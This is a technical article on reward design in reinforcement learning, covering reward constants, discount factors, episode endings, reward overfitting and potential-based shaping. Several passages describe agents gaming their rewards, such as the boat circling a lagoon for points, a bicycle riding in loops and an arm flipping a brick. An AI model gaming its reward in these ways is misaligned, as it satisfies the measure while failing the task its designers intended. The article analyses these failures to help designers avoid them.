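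An agent's starting Q-values can matter even when it gets excellent guidance. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with a reward of zero for every best move and a negative reward for every other move. Agents with starting Q-values of 1 or −1 did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero did well quickly but took a while to become stable, and lowering the starting values to −0.01 solved that.

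Large constants cause a different problem in neural networks. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their robot tasks. With γ = 0.99, this adds 10,000 to the value of every state, so a 1% estimation error is 100 points, which can hide the differences between good and bad states. Performance fell in nearly all 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and in about a dozen the trained agent did worse than one acting at random.

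*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that much smaller constants can disrupt PPO. The agent defended a simulated computer network and received 1 when the network was safe and 0 when it was compromised, minus a constant of up to 1.5 in both cases. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 would lower the values by 50. The neural network's first value estimates are then so far off that they trigger gradient clipping, which limits how much the algorithm can change the neural network in one update. The limit covers both the value estimates and the policy, so correcting the estimates takes up most of each update and the policy hardly improves.

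Wan and colleagues tested a remedy called reward centering, in which the algorithm estimates the average reward and subtracts it from each reward. This removed the harm from the added constant and improved or maintained performance in their other tests. It only partly removed the harm from a high discount factor.

In tasks that can end early, adding a constant to the reward can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent stands ten steps from a goal worth 5 and one step from a pit worth 0. The run ends when the agent reaches either one or after 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

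| Constant added to every reward | Walk to the goal | Step into the pit | Pace until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −5 | −1 | −100 |
| +1 | 15 | 1 | 100 |

Designers commonly subtract 1 from the reward at each step to make an agent hurry. Here this penalty makes the pit the best choice, as would any penalty above about 0.56 per step. Adding a positive constant of any size rewards delay, because the agent collects it on every extra step and can still reach the goal at the end.

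Knox's condition for a constant shift to be harmless is that all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Hungry Thirsty meets this condition because its runs last 200 steps, but most tasks with a goal don't. Müller and Kudenko point out that the 2022 analysis of constant shifts overlooked this, though *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had already dealt with it. The 2014 method subtracts 1 − γ from every reward to encourage exploration. This alone would also encourage the agent to end each run quickly, so the method penalizes the agent for any steps it skips by finishing early.

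### When a run ends and how long a step lasts

A run can end because the task is over or because time has run out, and the algorithm has to treat these cases differently. When the task is over, no more reward can follow, so the final state has a value of zero. When time runs out, the agent could have kept earning reward, so Knox advises counting the estimated value of the last state. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Every state is then worth 100. If the algorithm treats a 200-step limit as the end of the task, the same state appears to be worth 87 at the beginning of a run and 1 on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time can't tell which value applies.

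The opposite mistake, not telling the algorithm when a round ends, can be just as damaging. Luo trained A2C on Catch, where it scored 0.996, and then hid the end-of-round signal. The game restarted as before and the rewards were the same, but the score fell to 0.0007. Adding an artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992.

Whether a fall counts as the end of a run can also change what a robot learns. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move forward, with a penalty of 10 for each fall. In one version, the algorithm SAC counted rewards only up to the fall. In the other, it also counted what the robot earned after the simulator put it back on its feet. Over 10,000 test steps, the first robot fell about once and earned 6.2 points per step, while the second fell 164 times and earned 8.0. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether that many falls is acceptable,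 but the setting that led to them is in the training code.

The size of the penalty for falling had a similar double role. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100 for another algorithm, TD3, the humanoid's falls dropped from 275 to about 6, and its other rewards rose from 6.2 to 7.8 points per step. A designer who set the penalty to match how bad a fall really is might therefore get a worse robot than one who exaggerated it. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty needs to be tuned to the algorithm as well as the task.

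The length of a time step is another engineering choice that can change the task. The reward that Isele and colleagues used at intersections subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second and favours crossing unless the risk of a crash exceeds about one in six. If an engineer makes the car decide twice as often without changing the reward function, the time penalty per second doubles. Waiting until the 20-second limit then returns −2 instead of −1, and the acceptable crash risk rises to about one in four. Future rewards are also discounted twice as fast per second, unless the engineer raises the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.995.

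### Finding the reward and learning from it

Shorter steps also make random exploration less effective. Random moves tend to cancel out, so an agent that makes ten times as many moves, each a tenth as long, typically gets only about a third as far in the same time.

To gauge how much help an agent needs, Laud and DeJong (2003) define the reward horizon in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. It is roughly the number of decisions the agent must make before it can reliably tell from the rewards whether the first was right. For an algorithm that tries every possible plan within the horizon, they prove that learning time grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. In the maze of 25 squares, a reward only at the exit gives a horizon of 24 moves from the start, so the algorithm must compare 4²⁴ sequences. A correct hint at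 every square would reduce the horizon to one move and leave four options. Practical algorithms search more efficiently, but Laud and DeJong found that Q-learning also benefits from a shorter horizon.

An agent can find the reward and still fail to learn from it. Luo tested this with DeepSea, a task that gives the reward only after an unbroken series of correct moves. When the task needed 12 correct moves, A2C found the reward in all 15 training runs, and its final success rate was 89%. With 14 moves, it found the reward in 12 of the 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero. A designer who saw only that the agent had reached the goal might wrongly conclude that it needed no more help.

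### Ranking reward functions under different algorithms

Booth and colleagues tested how often a reward function that works well in one setting works badly in another. They used the Hungry Thirsty grid, where a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Choosing each number from nine values between −1 and 1 gives 6,561 functions. They removed some that obviously encouraged the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each of these functions for 2,000 runs. An agent's score was the total number of steps during training on which it was not hungry, so the score measured how fast the agent learned as well as how well it ended up.

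Booth and colleagues repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates and compared the rankings of the reward functions. Deep learning algorithms were too slow to test on so many functions, so for these algorithms they used 107 functions written by participants in their study of human experts. All 107 were valid at least when the food and water were in adjacent corners. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if two settings rank the functions identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

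| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
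| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that two randomly chosen reward functions rank in the same order under both settings about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

One of the reward functions with the biggest difference between discount factors gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, agents with γ = 0.8 averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger, while agents with γ = 0.99 averaged about 13,000. Starting Q-values may explain why the more far-sighted agents did worse. An endless series of −1 rewards is worth −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the Q-values began near zero, as they usually do, the agents with γ = 0.99 had to lower their estimates much further.

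The largest difference between algorithms came from a reward function that gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Out of a million steps, DDQN averaged 232,055 without hunger and A2C averaged 107. These figures exaggerate the typical difference, because Booth and colleagues picked the most extreme case. When they ran 30 more trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference. A2C may have learned to stand at the water and drink, which earns a steady 0.2.

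The low correlations are harder to interpret than these examples. Booth and colleagues removed only reward functions that were trivially wrong. The rule they describe would leave 3,996 functions, but 5,196 remained, so they probably applied a looser one. Many of the remaining functions may therefore encourage the wrong behaviour under any algorithm. Such functions would score close to zero under every algorithm and their order would be random, which would pull the correlation towards zero.

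But luck in how the failures ranked probably can't explain the whole result. If some functions failed in both settings and the rest ranked the same in both, the correlation would fall to 0.07 only if about 96% of the functions failed. The 107 functions from experts should also include fewer bad ones, yet most of their correlations were just as low. Those rankings also contain some luck, since each score averages only ten agents and the positions of the food and water varied.

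Booth and colleagues also studied only one small task. The reward could not depend on the agent's location, so there were fewer ways to tailor it to an algorithm than in most real projects. They showed that a good reward function can fail when the algorithm or its settings change, but not how often this happens in larger tasks.

A reward function is overfit if it beats some alternative in the settings where the designer tested it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings. The term "reward overfitting" comes from an analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data. Reward overfitting can also distort research. Suppose a team tunes a reward function for its new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and finds that performance drops. The component may be useful, or the reward function may just suit the complete algorithm better.

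### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues approached the same dependence from the other direction. Instead of asking which reward function describes the task, they asked which one would make a particular learner do best at it. This is the optimal reward problem:

r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from the reward function r, F is the measure of success by which the designer judges the agent, and E is the average over chance and the environments the agent might face. Since h depends on how the agent learns, a different algorithm can have a different r\*.

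They searched 3,240 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty grid, using agents that lived for 75,000 steps without a restart. They tuned the learning rate and exploration rate separately for each function, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the differences. Every function that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best function set this penalty at 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around that value helped. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

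Booth and colleagues found a different best reward function from Singh and colleagues on the same grid, with the same discount factor of 0.99. It gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry, whether or not it was thirsty, which is the task metric rescaled and shifted down. Their runs restarted every 200 steps, and their nine reward values did not include the −0.01 in Singh and colleagues' function. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the task metric itself. Hints are therefore not always useful, even when it seems obvious that the agent should drink.

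In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. A reward for eating would have taught it nothing during those steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when it opened a box than when it didn't. The agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so it could eat as soon as the food appeared.

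Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied which of an agent's limitations make it useful to give the agent a reward that differs from the designer's goal. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three corridors and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. It sometimes needed to look eight steps ahead to see a worm. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus made no difference to a bird that did no planning, since it moved at random whatever the reward. It helped considerably when the bird planned between one and seven steps ahead, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning did. It gave no benefit at depths of eight or more.

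They also limited what the agent could perceive or represent. In one test, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. In another, it could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In a third, its model of the world could not represent how a fan's wind depended on where the worm was. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Limitation | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Strong reference agent |
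|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden from view | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one moving at random, which ate 6 worms per 1,000 steps. In the dark room, the bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and out on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions had been poor, so it took the longer way around.

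When Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards tuned for the dark room and the wind, they worked almost as well, because both compensated for a weakness that the bird had in both places. This result is compatible with the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, since here the environment changed while the learner stayed the same.

These were very small worlds, and the researchers found the rewards by simulating many lifetimes, which would be impractical for a real robot. A second paper from the same year, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* by Sorg, Lewis and Singh, introduced a method that improves the reward gradually during a single lifetime.

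### Should the reward depend on the algorithm?

The textbook advice implies that a reward function should define the task in the same way for every algorithm. This is useful because a team can change its algorithm without changing the reward function, and researchers can compare algorithms fairly. A reward that compensates for one algorithm's weaknesses can also become wrong when someone fixes them.

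A designer can also solve many of the problems with scale, constants and time limits by changing the algorithm. PopArt handles large rewards, reward centering removes a constant, and treating time limits correctly takes almost no extra work. A designer who instead adjusts the reward until training works may be hiding a fault in the software. But none of these techniques would have helped the bird find a worm beyond its planning depth. Its designer could have given it deeper planning or a better model if the computing budget allowed. Otherwise, changing the reward was the practical way to help.

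The objection is right for a perfect optimiser. Such an agent finds the policy with the highest expected return, so the task metric is already the best possible reward, and a hint can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that changing the reward does not benefit agents without limits, and the bird that planned eight steps ahead is an example. For a limited learner, the best reward can differ from the task metric in ways that depend on the particular limitation. The useful amount of help therefore changes as the algorithm improves, and a designer has to check it again after each upgrade.

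Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm. Knox treats the discount factor in much the same way. Knox also recommends first writing a reward function without hints, then adding any hints in a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the return without them falls, the agent is learning to collect the hints at the expense of the task.

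## Why do helpful extra rewards produce the wrong behaviour?

Designers usually give shaping rewards for something that tends to accompany success, such as getting closer to a destination or touching the ball in a soccer match. An agent can often do more of the rewarded thing without succeeding. The best-known cases come from games and simulated robots, and most are simple enough that the cause is clear.

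### Bonuses the agent can collect again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that the reward function did reward this behaviour, in a passage quoted in Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on the shaping theory of Ng and colleagues. If the goal is far away, each lap takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and then the same distance back, so the agent earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while returning.

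*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, retells the story differently, with the bonus given for balancing. The agent may then circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall, which would end the bonuses. The behaviour looks the same as in the original, but a penalty for riding away from the goal would do little to correct it.

Ng and colleagues reported a similar failure in a soccer-playing robot. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the behaviour as switching back and forth between two states, touching the ball and not touching it, which earned the reward again with each new touch.

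A bonus for ball contact can be safe if the designer limits its total. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller describe a simulated team for the 1998 RoboCup competition, which they produced by genetic programming, a method that repeatedly selects and recombines the programs with the best scores. They expected that goals alone would give the programs almost nothing to learn from, so they added smaller rewards. In each game, a player could gain at most 0.001 points for getting near the ball, 0.01 for kicking it and 0.1 for keeping it in the opponent's half, while a goal was worth 1 point. Tapping the ball all game was therefore worth at most a hundredth of a goal, and once a team could score, the small rewards had no appreciable effect.

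This scheme suits genetic programming because selection depends on how teams' scores compare, so a thousandth of a point can separate two otherwise equal teams. An algorithm that changes its policy in proportion to the reward would barely respond to a bonus that small. A reinforcement learning designer who copied these numbers could end up with bonuses that do no harm but don't help the agent learn.

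The most famous case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

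OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. They had not added a hint to a correct reward, but *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) still classes the target points as a badly designed shaping reward. The points did work like one, because they rewarded something that normally happens on the way to the finish. The problem also depended on the targets reappearing. If they had not, the lagoon would have been worth three hits and the agent would have had to move on.

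### The corridor

Klassen's lecture reduces the bicycle to a short corridor, where the returns are easy to calculate. The goal is four steps from the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives 100 and ends the run. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal except the last. Those forward steps then give 2, while a backward step still gives −1.

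An agent that walks straight to the goal gets

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

An agent that steps forward and back forever gets

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

The table compares the two for the bonus of 3 and for a smaller one.

| Bonus | Discount factor γ | Return from walking to the goal | Return from stepping forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 106 | 501 |
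| 2 | 0.999 | 103 | 0.5 |

As in the maze of 25 squares, raising the discount factor is enough to make pacing the better choice. With the bonus of 3, increasing it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the value of pacing by ten but hardly changes the value of the goal, because the goal is so close. The optimal policy switches from walking to pacing at a discount factor of about 0.995.

The size of the bonus matters because each trip forward and back incurs a penalty of 2. A bonus of 2 only cancels that penalty, so pacing earns almost nothing whatever the discount factor γ. A larger bonus gives each trip a net positive reward, but the agent still goes to the goal until the bonus exceeds 4 at γ = 0.99, or about 2.2 at γ = 0.999.

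A time limit does not remove the incentive to pace. Suppose runs last at most 100 steps, the designer does not discount rewards, and the agent can see the clock. The best policy is to pace for 96 steps, which earns 48 points, and then walk to the goal, which earns another 106. The agent's success rate is 100%, but it takes 25 times as long as it should to reach the goal.

A reward cycle is a series of steps that returns the agent to where it began with a net gain in reward. The bicycle's laps, the soccer robot's vibration and the boat's circuit of the lagoon are all examples. According to Parr's slides, when there is no discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero to avoid such cycles. In the corridor, the designer could meet this rule by subtracting 3 points for each backward step. Potential-based shaping extends this idea to discounted rewards.

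### A part taken for the whole

A designer can remove every reward cycle and still reward behaviour that falls short of the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent controlled nine joints and had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, for each attempt. It learned nothing when rewarded only for stacked bricks, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate stages.

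| State of the bricks | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The height rule works as a test for grasping because the brick can't stay 3 cm above the table unless the arm is holding it. But the height must be measured from a particular point on the brick. In one version, Popov and colleagues used the wrong point, and the agent learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is flipped.

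Height was a good sign of a grasp as long as the brick stayed upright, but a person picturing the task would be unlikely to think of stating that condition. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions would rule out the flip, but they are easy to forget, and each omission leaves the agent another way to satisfy the description without doing the task.

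Rewarding one stage of a task can produce behaviour that hinders a later stage, even when the designer measures each stage correctly. In another of Popov and colleagues' attempts, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. The arm earned the grasping reward for holding the brick in any position, but it could place the brick from only some of those positions.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) discusses a recent version of this mistake. It describes a reward model that estimates how close a robot is to completing a delicate task. The obvious way to use the estimate is to reward the robot for each increase and penalize it for each decrease. Ignoring discounting, the robot then gains nothing by moving back and forth, but *Robo-Dopamine* argues that it would still have a reason to stop at a safe point rather than risk the final step.

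Suppose a robot is learning to push a plug into a socket and is rewarded for changes in a progress score, which now stands at 0.9. Success would raise the score to 1, while a slip would knock the plug away and lower it to 0.2, with no time left to recover. Trying either gains 0.1 or loses 0.7, so it is worthwhile only if the robot succeeds more than seven times in eight. A robot that succeeds half the time gets more reward by holding the plug beside the socket and waiting. If the only reward were 1 for completion, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Adding that reward to the progress rewards lowers the required success rate from 88% to 39%, which is still high enough to discourage a beginner.

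### Detours and gaps

Distance rewards mislead an agent wherever the route turns away from the goal, as in the maze of 25 squares. Suppose a robot on a grid is in a dead end, two squares from its goal, with a wall in between. At each step, it loses 1 point for every square of distance from the goal. The route around the wall takes ten moves, and the first four take the robot away from the goal, to a distance of six squares.

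If the robot stays where it is, it loses 2 points a step forever. With γ = 0.99, its return is −200, compared with about −32 for going round, so the detour is clearly better. But each of the first four moves of the detour makes the next reward worse, so a learner that judges moves by their early results will learn to stay in the dead end. If it picks one of the four directions at random on 10% of its steps and otherwise heads back towards the wall, the chance of making those four moves in a row is about one in 2.6 million. An agent with no hint would wander and probably find the way round sooner.

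With a lower discount factor, the problem lies in the reward itself rather than in learning. At γ = 0.9, staying put returns −20 and going around returns about −24. The robot would then maximise its return by staying, because discounting removes most of the benefit of reaching the goal.

The Lego task had the same kind of trap, but without a wall. Popov and colleagues found that one agent held the brick but did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the agent that learned not to touch its box had a similar problem, because its first clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

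### Is the reward or the learner at fault?

An agent that circles and an agent stuck behind a wall both fail to reach the goal, but they need different remedies. To check a reward function for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run in which the agent misbehaved, changing it as little as possible to remove the misbehaviour, and estimating the return of both versions. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the misbehaviour.

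If the intended behaviour has a higher return than the learned behaviour, the reward function already favours it and the learner has failed to find it. The calculation has to use the algorithm's discount factor, so an apparent fault in the reward function can come from its combination with the discount factor.

| Case | Return from the unwanted behaviour | Return from the intended behaviour | At fault |
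|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, γ = 0.99 | 51 | 103 | Learner, if it paces |
| Corridor, γ = 0.999 | 501 | 106 | Reward |
| Boat | 20% above the human average | Less than circling, even at best | Reward |
| Dead end, γ = 0.99 | −200 | −32 | Learner |
| Dead end, γ = 0.9 | −20 | −24 | Reward |
| Flipped brick against a stacked one | At most 37.5 | Over 100 | Learner |
| Flipped brick against a lifted one | 0.25 per step | 0.25 per step | Reward |

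The boat is the clearest of the historical cases because OpenAI compared the scores directly and found that the agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. Randløv and Alstrøm's remark about the bicycle shows that circling earned reward, but not that it earned more than reaching the goal. The reward was probably at fault, since there was no limit to the number of laps, but that depends on the discount factor and on how much the goal was worth. The same is true of the soccer robot.

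The agent flipped the Lego brick because the grasping reward was wrong, though a weakness in the learner may also have kept it from stacking. The reward gave a flipped brick as much as a properly lifted one, and flipping is easier. The agent then could not learn to stack from there. Under the rewards that Popov and colleagues published, a flipped brick receives at most 0.25 for each of 150 steps, or 37.5, while agents that stacked reliably had returns above 100. If these values were in use when the agent flipped the brick, it was missing a much larger reward. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to any flaw in the algorithm. They are right about the grasping reward, but a better learner might have learned to stack the brick in spite of it.

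The agent that did not let go of the brick was a simpler case. Popov and colleagues' most detailed reward gave up to 0.5 per step for holding the brick close to its place on the stack. If releasing the brick interrupted the reward for half a second, the agent would lose at most 5 points, and it would recover them in another half second once the brick was stacked. Stacking earned much more under this reward, so the failure came from the learner.

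When the problem is in how the agent learns, the designer may not need to change the reward. Popov and colleagues found that agents rewarded for reaching, grasping and stacking learned to grasp but got no further. Agents solved the task with a smoother set of rewards, which included one for bringing the brick closer to its place. When the researchers instead started each episode at a random point along the path of an already trained controller, the agent learned from the success reward alone. All their training runs then produced a reliable policy within a million steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task, but it gives the agent no bonus to exploit.

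When the reward is wrong, improving the learner can make its behaviour worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. In the corridor at γ = 0.999, an agent that explores badly might walk to the goal a few times and settle for 106, while a better one would discover how to get 501.

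The comparison covers only the misbehaviour that the designer has seen, so a reward function can pass and still contain another loophole. The result also depends on how well the agent could perform the intended behaviour. In the plug example, a robot that succeeds half the time does better by waiting, while one that succeeds 95% of the time does better by trying. If more practice would get the robot to that level, the reward favours the skill once it is learned but discourages the practice needed to learn it.

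### Faster learning and a lower ceiling

The boat's behaviour was obvious to anyone who watched it, but shaping can also produce an agent that does the task competently and never as well as it could. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the boat's circling in published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They suggest that designers find such loopholes by trial and error and adjust the reward until they disappear. This process is much less likely to catch a small, permanent loss of performance.

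Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained cars in a racing game with a reward that encouraged them to stay near the centre of the track. This reward helps early in training, when the cars would otherwise keep leaving the road. But the fastest line through a bend uses the full width of the track. They reported that the cars did not take the best lines, partly because the cars always tried to return to the centre.

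Suppose a car receives a reward of 100 for finishing a lap and a penalty of 1 for each second. A lap on the racing line takes 80 seconds, 40 of them near the centre of the track. A lap along the centre takes 90 seconds. The designer adds a bonus for each second near the centre.

| Bonus per second near the centre | Return on the racing line | Return along the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
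| 0.1 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 37 |

At 0.1, the bonus gives useful guidance and the racing line remains the best policy. At 0.3, it makes the car ten seconds slower per lap, however long the car trains. The car would still finish every lap, and its return would rise smoothly to 37. The designer would notice the problem only by comparing the lap time with that of a car trained without the bonus, and that car might have taken much longer to learn to finish a lap.

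A reward for a real objective can also slow the car down, but the designer may want it to. Knox and colleagues use the example of fuel. If the reward gives fuel its proper weight, driving more slowly to save some is a worthwhile trade. Staying in the centre has no value of its own, so any time the car loses by doing so is wasted. Extra rewards like this can also be dangerous. Knox and colleagues note that a penalty for changing lanes, which one of the driving papers used, would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

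*AtomicRL* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot arms. It compared two rewards on long manipulation tasks, starting from a deliberately weak policy. One rewarded small amounts of progress throughout the task, and the other rewarded only the completion of each subtask. When the robot rarely succeeded, the denser reward guided its exploration and sped up early learning. But under SAPO, one of the two algorithms tested, the sparser subtask reward gave better results overall. *AtomicRL* suggests that as the policy improves, continuing to reward small gains may overwhelm the reward for finishing. The paper describes this advantage only for SAPO, so it may depend on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards.

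They gradually reduced the weight of the dense reward during training, so that the final reward dominated by the end. In the racing example, reducing the bonus from 0.3 to zero would make the racing line the better policy once the bonus fell below 0.2. The car would still have to discover that line after a long time learning to stay in the centre, but if it failed at that stage, the cause would be the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

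*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also recommends withdrawing the hints gradually, and warns that abrupt changes shift the values the algorithm is trying to estimate and can leave the policy suited to an intermediate goal. Like Knox, it advises designers to track each part of the reward separately, along with the success rate and any violations of safety limits. For the racing car, a chart of these parts would show the centre bonus climbing to its maximum while the lap time stopped improving at 90 seconds.

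## Can extra rewards be added without changing the task?

Parr's rule for avoiding reward cycles requires the shaping rewards around any closed loop to add up to zero. A designer can follow this rule in every environment by giving each state a number, its potential, and rewarding the agent only for changes in that number. In the same way, a hiker who walks in a circle finishes at the altitude of the starting point, however hilly the route was. The potential, written Φ, can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

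F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this F to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, whichever potential the designer chooses. A designer can therefore give a bad hint without changing the task. But the theorem doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds an optimal policy, and a real agent may have to stop training before it does.

### Why the gains cancel

On entering a state, the agent receives γ times that state's potential. On leaving it one step later, the agent loses the full potential, but the delay multiplies that loss by γ as well, so the two amounts are equal. Over a run of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

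total extra return = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(first state) whatever route the agent took. The same is true of a discounted run that never ends, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. Each lap of a loop adds nothing if there is no discounting. Discounting can give a single lap a small gain or loss, but an agent that loops forever still gets the same total extra reward as one that heads for the goal.

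As a simple check, suppose the four squares before the goal in the four-step corridor have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.999. Each of the first three steps forward earns an extra reward of just under 3, and a step back from the second square to the first earns −3.

| Extra reward | Return from walking to the goal | Return from stepping forward and back |
|---|---|---|
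| None | 97 | −1,000 |
| 3 for each of the first three forward steps | 106 | 501 |
| Potential-based | 97 | −1,000 |

The potential-based reward gives the agent nearly the same encouragement at the start as the simple bonus, but it leaves both returns unchanged. It does this partly by subtracting 9 at the last step, so the agent receives 91 instead of 100 for reaching the goal.

### The proof

The general proof uses the Bellman equation, which states that the optimal Q-value of an action is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

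Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The last Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The two potentials after R are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

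Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal Q-value for that task. It differs from the original optimal Q-value by Φ(s), which depends only on the state, so whichever action had the highest Q-value in a state still has it.

The same subtraction applies to any fixed policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the optimum in the original task therefore also falls 2 points short in the shaped one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state with zero potential.

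Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. This result assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what the original reward is. Suppose the agent gets a bonus for walking through a door on the way to the exit. If the door locks behind it, the agent can collect the bonus only once, and leaving by the exit is still the best thing to do next. But if the door opens both ways, the agent may be better off walking back and forth to collect the bonus repeatedly. The designer has to know how the door works to tell whether the bonus is safe.

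The converse therefore doesn't mean that every other kind of bonus changes the optimal policy. In the corridor, the simple bonus of 3 left it unchanged at γ = 0.99. But potential-based shaping is the only kind that a designer can add to an unfamiliar task without checking its effect on the optimal policy.

### Distances and flags

Ng and colleagues tried the method on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 point. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Since random moves roughly cancel out, the agent could expect to make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they estimated the value of a state as

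Φ₀ = −(number of squares to the goal) / 0.8

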